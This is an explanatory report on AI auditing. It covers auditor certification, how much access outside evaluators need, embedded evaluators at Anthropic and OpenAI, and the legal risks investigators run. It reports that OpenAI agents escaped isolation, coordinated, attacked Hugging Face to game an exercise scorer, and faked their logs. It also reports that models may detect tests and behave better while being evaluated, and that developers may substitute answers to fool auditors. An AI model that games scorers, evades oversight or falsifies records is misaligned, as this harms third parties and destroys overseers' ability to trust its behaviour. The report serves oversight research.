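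| Discipline | Suspension or expulsion, sometimes with a legal ban on practising | An issuer may withdraw its certificate, but the holder can usually keep auditing |

Two interviewees suggested that regulators punish certified auditors who break professional rules. Without enforcement, a certificate shows only that its holder once met the requirements.

### What two certificates require

Those requirements vary widely. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) awards a certificate in AI governance. Under its 2025 rules, a candidate needed no degree, audit experience or earlier qualification. The exam had 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws that apply to it and how organisations should manage it. Holders had to complete 20 hours of further study every two years. Groves and colleagues class the IAPP's training as a scheme for people who work inside companies,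 so it was not designed to prepare outsiders to challenge a company.

ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, launched a certificate in AI auditing in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accountancy qualification. ISACA's own main qualification normally requires five years of relevant work, though education can replace some of it. The AI exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on audit techniques, governance and the running of AI systems.

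ISACA's certificate is therefore better evidence that someone has worked as an auditor, but neither exam requires candidates to audit an AI system. A multiple-choice question can test whether someone knows that training data should be representative, but not whether they would have noticed that a model's training data included too few young people, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. In a practical exam, examiners could give every candidate the same flawed system and count the faults each one found, though this would cost more to run and mark.

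Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, law and risk management, with additional qualifications for particular industries. A bank or hospital could then see which part of an audit a person was trained to do. But an auditor working in several countries might still need several certificates, unless governments agreed to recognise each other's.

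### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market. The department could not tell how good the services were, and it found that none of the existing certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body.

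DSIT considered supporting three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying particular methods (such as a bias audit), and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying methods could suggest that experts agreed on them when they did not, and might make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification under a similar scheme for cybersecurity products typically took six months to a year, and many firms avoided it because of the cost. Accrediting firms would need technical standards that mostly did not exist yet.

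DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body, even for individuals. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use.

The government therefore began with a consortium, announced in June 2026 and led by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has a year to define the skills auditors need and to write a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process. It will also work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine. Auditors will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. In *One year on*, a review of progress since the roadmap, the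 technology trade association techUK reports that the code and skills framework are still being developed.

A voluntary register would help clients find auditors who have accepted the code. It would have much less power over auditors who ignored the code, since they could legally keep working after being removed. The government could strengthen the register by following the example of British accountancy. It could leave general advice open to anyone but reserve certain audits, such as those of systems that decide on benefits, for people on the register. That would require legislation and, before that, some agreement on what a competent audit involves.

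### A proposed licence for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation scheme for people who audit the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Candidates would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add specialist endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend). Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. In some settings, such as government purchasing, only an accredited organisation might be allowed to do the audit.

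People without accreditation could still carry out limited tasks, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues particularly hope to recruit academics, including doctoral students, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income. Recruiting them could expand the supply of auditors faster than training newcomers. It would also let some university researchers see confidential material they cannot access now, though only under the audit's terms.

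An accredited auditor can still do bad work, so the plan includes an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who fell short. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. Government would give final approval to the standards. To limit capture by a single government, several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members. The board would also include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

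Under the proposal, policymakers would create the inspecting body, and the AI evaluation field would set up the accreditation scheme. If the field acts before legislators do, evaluators may start by accrediting one another, with no outside body to check their decisions.

### Certifying people before the methods work

A profession can teach its members to apply a method correctly before anyone knows whether the method measures the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75.

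Suppose a tool picks 20% of candidates by lottery. With enough applicants, its impact ratio for women will be close to 1, the best possible score, although the tool is useless for choosing staff. Several people interviewed for *Going pro?* criticised the law because its measure leaves out accuracy. A certified auditor could calculate the ratio correctly and still tell an employer little about whether the tool worked.

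Standards for how organisations manage AI have a different weakness. Auditors use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, to check whether a company has certain processes, but companies can meet some of its criteria with either very little work or a great deal. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the standard was not really useful if "I could build a Walmart between the two" levels of effort.

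Evaluation methods also change quickly. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were 80% "non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who passed an exam on evaluating older chatbots might therefore have to relearn most of the job.

Supporters of professionalisation can reply that medicine licensed doctors before its treatments were perfect. Shared training would also make it easier to discover which methods fail, because auditors would apply them in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. That would be a sensible test before issuing many certificates. Agreement would not be enough, though, since ten auditors using the impact ratio would all approve a system that chose people by lottery.

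The public may also assume that a certificate means more than it does. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. A badge that shows only that an auditor passed an exam could easily mislead people into thinking the audited product is safe.

### Who might be shut out

Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that accreditation could exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups, who may know a harmful system from experience. In the welfare investigations, for example, welfare recipients in Rotterdam helped reporters decide what to test, but they would probably not have met ISACA's entry requirements.

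This danger depends on what the law reserves for accredited people. If only accredited auditors could certify a product, a journalist would still be free to investigate and publish. The harm would be greater if lawmakers also limited legal protection or access to data to accredited people. Even without such rules, an agency might dismiss a claimants' group as unqualified instead of answering its evidence. *Going pro?* also quotes an auditor who feared that only the largest consultancies could meet the audit requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act.

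There is a case for some exclusion, because a person who strongly feels that a score is unfair may still misread the data, and a company deserves an auditor who understands its system. Requiring each audit team to include both technical specialists and people with experience of the system's effects would meet this concern without making everyone pass the same exam. In the 2022 survey, only 41% of the auditors who answered the question considered it critical to involve people at risk of harm, and just two respondents linked to documents showing they had done so. Professional rules could require auditors to involve these people, which most apparently would not do otherwise.

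### Members' interests and the public's

Professional bodies often depend on their members for money and expertise, and members benefit when entry is difficult and complaints stay private. In AI assurance, the people defining the profession may also later sell its qualifications or services. BCS says its recommendations appear throughout the government's roadmap, and it now leads the consortium that will design the profession. This involvement may reflect its experience, but it also gives BCS an interest in the result.

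The consortium's eight founding members include standards and accreditation bodies, a measurement laboratory, two individual experts and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of them represents benefit claimants, patients or workers, though the consortium also has observers. Industry has its own advisory group, which techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes as a way to embed the views of companies that build, buy and deploy AI. The government also wants the assurance market to grow, but tougher discipline could slow that growth by removing auditors or discouraging clients.

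### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditing was an established profession long before the American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed qualified accountants who were subject to a code of ethics, and the large American firms reviewed one another's work. In January 2002, Andersen announced that a review by its rival Deloitte had found its audit practice sound. Firms that review one another have reason to be lenient, and AI evaluators who accredited one another could have the same incentive.

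In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them or bar them from this work. It is the main model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. They also cite research in which audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings personally. An AI register could easily adopt the same requirement.

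The PCAOB's inspections show why someone has to keep checking qualified people. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the failure rate for all audits is probably lower. The fall may also partly reflect which audits they chose. Still, outsiders had no comparable figures before the PCAOB existed.

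Exams and ethics training have not prevented misconduct either. In 2022 the accountancy firm EY paid a US$100 million penalty after some of its American auditors cheated on the ethics part of their licensing exams. Two years later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from auditing listed companies, over failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm was registered with the PCAOB throughout, which did not stop the bad audits but gave the authorities a permission they could withdraw.

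An AI oversight board would start with fewer agreed standards than the PCAOB did. American accountants had worked for decades with detailed rules on matters such as when a company may count a sale as income, so PCAOB inspectors could check an audit against them. No equivalent rules exist for many claims about AI, such as a developer's statement that its model is safe. Inspectors could still check whether an auditor had tested the right version of the model, kept proper records and reported bad results, but they would have more trouble deciding whether the auditor's conclusion was right.

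## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

An auditor can follow every professional rule and still reach the wrong conclusion because the company shows too little of its system. Evaluators usually ask for more access, and companies usually resist. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Examining a hiring tool's answers may be enough to find that it treats men and women differently, but not to find out whether its maker ignored a warning from its own staff.

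### From answers to company records

With *black-box access*, an evaluator sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT this way when its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. Such a test can show how the system responds to particular inputs, but not why.

*Grey-box access* also shows the evaluator some of the numbers behind an answer. A hiring tool that returns "reject" may have scored the applicant just below the cut-off or far below it. An evaluator who sees the scores can tell whether a foreign name lowers them, even when the decision stays the same. For a language model, the equivalent numbers are the probabilities it gave to each word in its reply.

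*White-box access* lets evaluators see a model's internal workings. A neural network processes each input through a series of layers, with each layer passing a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Evaluators can search the activations for information that the model's answer leaves out. If they also have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they can run and alter their own copy.

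Information about a model's training helps explain why it behaves as it does. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the American health algorithm to its cause because they knew what its developer had trained it to predict. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions failed.

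Company records are more about the organisation than the model. When the American non-profit evaluator METR reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can show whether a company monitors every place where it uses a model, and what managers did when somebody reported a problem.

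Finally, logs of real use show what happens outside a test, such as how often a chatbot gives teenagers harmful advice. These logs are also the most private material a company holds.

Greater technical access does not automatically give an evaluator the other kinds of evidence. Even someone with a complete copy of a model may know nothing about its users. Similarly, an investigator may have read every internal memo without ever testing the model.

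### Seven steps for measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues wanted to measure how much each extra piece of access improves an audit. They also varied two resources that debates about access tend to neglect, namely the number of queries an auditor can make and the auditor's computing power. Small neural networks, called probes, played the part of the auditor. The method has seven steps:

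1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as the gap between a model's decisions for two groups.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's performance, such as the average error in its estimate of the gap.
3. Design a probe that turns the information available into an answer. The researchers train it on cases where they know the truth, then test it on new ones.
4. Define the resources and the amounts of each to compare.
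5. Train and test a probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.
7. Draw lines between combinations that perform equally well, like the contour lines that join points of equal height on a map.

If a line of equal scores connects "little access, many queries" with "much access, few queries", an auditor can trade access for queries. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the score. The best score at each point is the least an auditor could achieve with those resources, because someone may later design a better probe.

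The researchers applied the method to three tasks. They measured probe size by the number of parameters, the values a network adjusts as it learns, and used it to represent computing power.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups in what the model predicts on average? | Does the reported answer belong to this input, or did the developer take it from another? | Has the model lied in its reply? |
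| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
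| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

### Fairness depends mostly on the number of queries

For the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A is the person's group. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce classifiers with a wide range of gaps between groups.

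More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that internal access helped so little, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

Ordinary statistics leads to the same conclusion about queries. Suppose an evaluator sends a hiring tool invented applications from men and women, and the tool shortlists 30% of each group. With 100 applications per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

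1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.127,

or about 13 percentage points. The evaluator has measured no gap, but the tool could still favour one group by 10 points. With 2,500 applications per group, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Twenty-five times as many queries make the estimate five times as precise, and the evaluator has still seen nothing inside the tool.

The finding about computing power is less convincing. A statistician would subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power. Goyal and colleagues' probes had to learn to estimate the gap from examples, so the benefit of a larger probe may come partly from using a neural network as the auditor.

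### More queries cannot expose substituted answers

Now suppose that the tool shortlists 30% of men and 15% of women, and that its maker knows which applications come from the evaluator. Each time the evaluator submits a woman's application, the maker sends back the tool's answer for a similar man. The evaluator wrongly concludes that the tool shortlists 30% of both groups. Increasing the number of applications per group from 2,500 to 250,000 would reduce the margin of error from 2.5 points to about a quarter of a point, but it would not reveal the 15-point gap.

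If an evaluator received answers that didn't belong to the applications it sent, extra queries would produce more of the same false answers and make the evaluator more certain of a false result. The margin of error allows for bad luck in the sample, but it is valid only if every answer belongs to the application the evaluator sent.

Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of cheating with substitute answers that were hard to spot. For each input, they found the most similar input on which the classifier had made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and reported that input's answer instead. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

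Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of probe size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so probes with full access to the layers were still often wrong. More queries helped when probes had access to more than the predictions, but the benefit mostly stopped at around 100 queries per model.

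Internal access makes cheating harder because the developer has more to fake. A developer can easily change a "no" to a "yes", but it is harder to produce several layers of activations that fit the evaluator's input. An evaluator without this access could look for cheating by comparing the test answers with decisions real applicants received. That would require the company's logs or volunteers willing to share their results.

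### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true. Some transcripts began with an instruction to be truthful and others with an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

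Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, a probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it scored 0.98. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all the transcripts.

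The value of access also varied between models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gives evaluators enough access to judge one model might give them too little to judge another.

These probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With all the transcripts and layers, they scored an average of 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely claiming not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. On one type, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. Extra data or access sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they trained on. An evaluator who relied on such a detector could miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include in its training data.

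### How far these results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny networks that took five numbers as input and learned from randomly generated data. Real hiring tools are messier, and their makers might cheat in ways that are easier or harder to catch. The simulated auditors learned from hundreds of models whose true gaps or false answers the researchers already knew, which no real auditor could do.

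The contour plots may also overstate how well the probes work. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and plotted the run that did best on the test data. A real auditor would not know which of 64 detectors to trust. "Access" in the experiments meant only outputs, scores and hidden layers, so the results don't indicate the value of training data, company documents or an interview.

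The study therefore supports matching each auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. It would be a poor basis for a law that fixed the number of queries or layers available to auditors.

### Models that suspect a test

Only a dishonest developer would substitute answers, but a language model can create a similar problem on its own. If it detects a test, it may behave better than it would with an ordinary user. An outside evaluator who sees only good behaviour then cannot tell whether the model is safe or has detected the test. More test questions will not help if the model detects those as well.

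Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" as one of three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that a model may do serious harm inside the company long before then, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument.

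More access can make test results easier to interpret. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can see the raw text may find remarks about whether the model is being tested. The absence of such remarks would be weaker evidence, because the text may not include everything that affects the answer. Access to logs also lets the evaluator compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work.

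### Six days at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a chance to examine real misbehaviour. OpenAI had set AI agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored the exercises, so that they could trick it.

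OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The researchers were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. They were also not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

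The investigators could not send questions to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what changed. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

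On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler, broader search. To check this larger set, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts that produced them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though many transcripts were missing small parts.

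Full logs would not have solved every problem. The agents had researched ways to falsify their records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledged that the model sometimes made mistakes and might have given a misleading account.

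OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The researchers still learned a great deal that nobody could have discovered by testing a public product, and OpenAI gave them more time and data than it had first agreed to. METR stood by its findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have this reason to be polite.

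### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators had tried to agree on better terms before the breach. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the forum. Its *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce plans to use the standard to report the conditions of its own work at OpenAI.

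A common checklist makes it harder for a company to advertise a narrow review as a full inspection, but disclosing the terms of a review does not improve them. The Hugging Face report already disclosed much of what a reader would want to know, including the scope, the data, OpenAI's right to redact, and the fact that nobody from outside could query the main model. Readers still had no results from outside tests of that model.

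On 18 September 2026 the forum went further with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. In it, more than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations called on all developers of the most advanced models to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Such a post would give an evaluator more opportunity than the six-day visit to OpenAI did to follow a model through training and notice problems the company had not thought to investigate.

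Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already committed the company in September to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company could therefore decide these things for itself.

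### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive this access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six people got company equipment and office space, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

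METR, which took no payment, had already begun a large assessment in August, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. That is about 140 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three visitors to OpenAI. METR's staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

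METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. An outsider could hardly have produced this estimate from public information. Outsiders also cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

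The access also led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it.

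Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is a real check, arguing that it is too small, has close social ties to the industry and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks exaggerates METR's power, because bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave. But METR's view on the warning threshold shows that it will publish a finding that a company might not like. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product.

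### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The known terms differ considerably among the four.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

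Transluce has six weeks, beginning in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many earlier transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

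OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the breach of Hugging Face involved an internal model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least somebody outside the company's management will see them.

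Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers complained that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

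Several of these arrangements leave what Adan and colleagues call a control gap. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI controls the data, the approval of staff and part of what the public can read. METR has far more freedom inside Anthropic, but only while Anthropic allows it to stay.

Embedding evaluators at a developer also suits some questions better than others. Evaluators at Anthropic's offices, for example, will not discover how a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation on developers' terms encourages a narrow focus on developers' concerns. A hospital or employer that uses somebody else's model often needs to test it in its own setting but rarely has the information to do so.

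### Secrets, privacy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even black-box access to work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data and build cheaper copies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Logs of real use may contain users' medical questions or passwords. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a security risk, so OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to it.

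Some evaluators could work without seeing a system's internals. A company that refuses to reveal the internals of its hiring tool might instead offer thousands of free queries, which would be enough to estimate a fairness gap if the company returned the tool's real answers. An evaluator who suspected the company of substituting other answers could not rely on this arrangement.

When an evaluator needs secret information, a secure facility can reduce the risk of leaks. The company keeps the model and records on its own isolated computers, and evaluators work there without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. Evaluators could query a dangerous model on a computer with no outside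 connection, though a model that can break out of a test environment would need very careful containment.

A company decides what to put in its own secure room, so evaluators may examine a model that differs from the one the public uses, or records from which someone has removed a damaging email. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the two highest levels are not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

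Providing a secure room also doesn't settle what information evaluators may take out of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a flaw that hackers could use, but a company could also use the time to delay bad news. Disputes over publication become more serious when the company can permanently remove evidence.

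The redactions in METR's Anthropic report have already caused such a dispute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the complete version. The company declined, saying that publishing the missing parts could speed up other developers' work. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) replied that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but Byrne's committee cannot check it without the complete report.

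With binding arbitration, the company and the evaluator would choose a technically qualified arbitrator before the work began. The arbitrator could read a disputed passage in the secure facility and rule within days. Under Transluce's current agreement, disputes go instead to OpenAI's managers and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be fair, but it belongs to the same corporate group as the company being assessed.

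An arbitrator can only apply the contract, though. If the contract lets a company remove any non-public information, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation, the company will win nearly every dispute. The parties would first have to agree to narrow what the company can remove, for example to details that would help someone steal a model or attack a computer system. The company would also risk an arbitrator wrongly releasing a secret, which it could not take back. An arbitrator could limit that risk by allowing an approximate figure in the public report and sending the exact one to a regulator.

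## What legal and political risks do outside investigators run?

Evaluators such as METR and Transluce accept a company's conditions in return for inside access. Investigators who work without permission avoid those conditions, but the company may close their accounts, sue them or demand their emails. The US government has also used immigration law against some of these investigators. Most well-documented disputes concern social media, which outsiders have studied for longer than chatbots. These disputes matter for AI because AI developers use similar contracts and could rely on the same laws.

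### How an investigator becomes exposed

A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it. The company's usage policy probably forbids the question, and anyone who opens an account agrees to that policy, so the test would breach the terms of service even if the researcher only wants to report the fault. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta prohibited many of the tests that had already exposed flaws in AI models.

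A company can respond by suspending the researcher's account, which may also end their other work on the same model. In a paper, Longpre and colleagues said they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. Southen is a co-author of the paper, and much of its other evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers. Nobody knows how common suspensions are, or how many people never started a project because they feared one.

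Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who gets into a computer without authorisation, and some violations are crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about whether either law covers a prompt worded to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. But in 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit, so outside investigators could face similar accusations.

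Some courts may read the hacking law narrowly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that an AI shopping tool had illegally "accessed" its servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. That was a preliminary ruling in a commercial dispute, so a researcher could not safely rely on it.

Investigators who publish their results can be sued for defamation, sometimes in several countries. X, the social media company owned by Elon Musk, sued the American watchdog Media Matters in Ireland over an article that X called defamatory. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the Irish case because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The judges did not decide whether the article was accurate. Media Matters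 had already spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). A small group could run out of money before a court decided whether its report was true.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them, along with information about why they had seen each one. Facebook's public advert archive left out much of this information. The company told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021.

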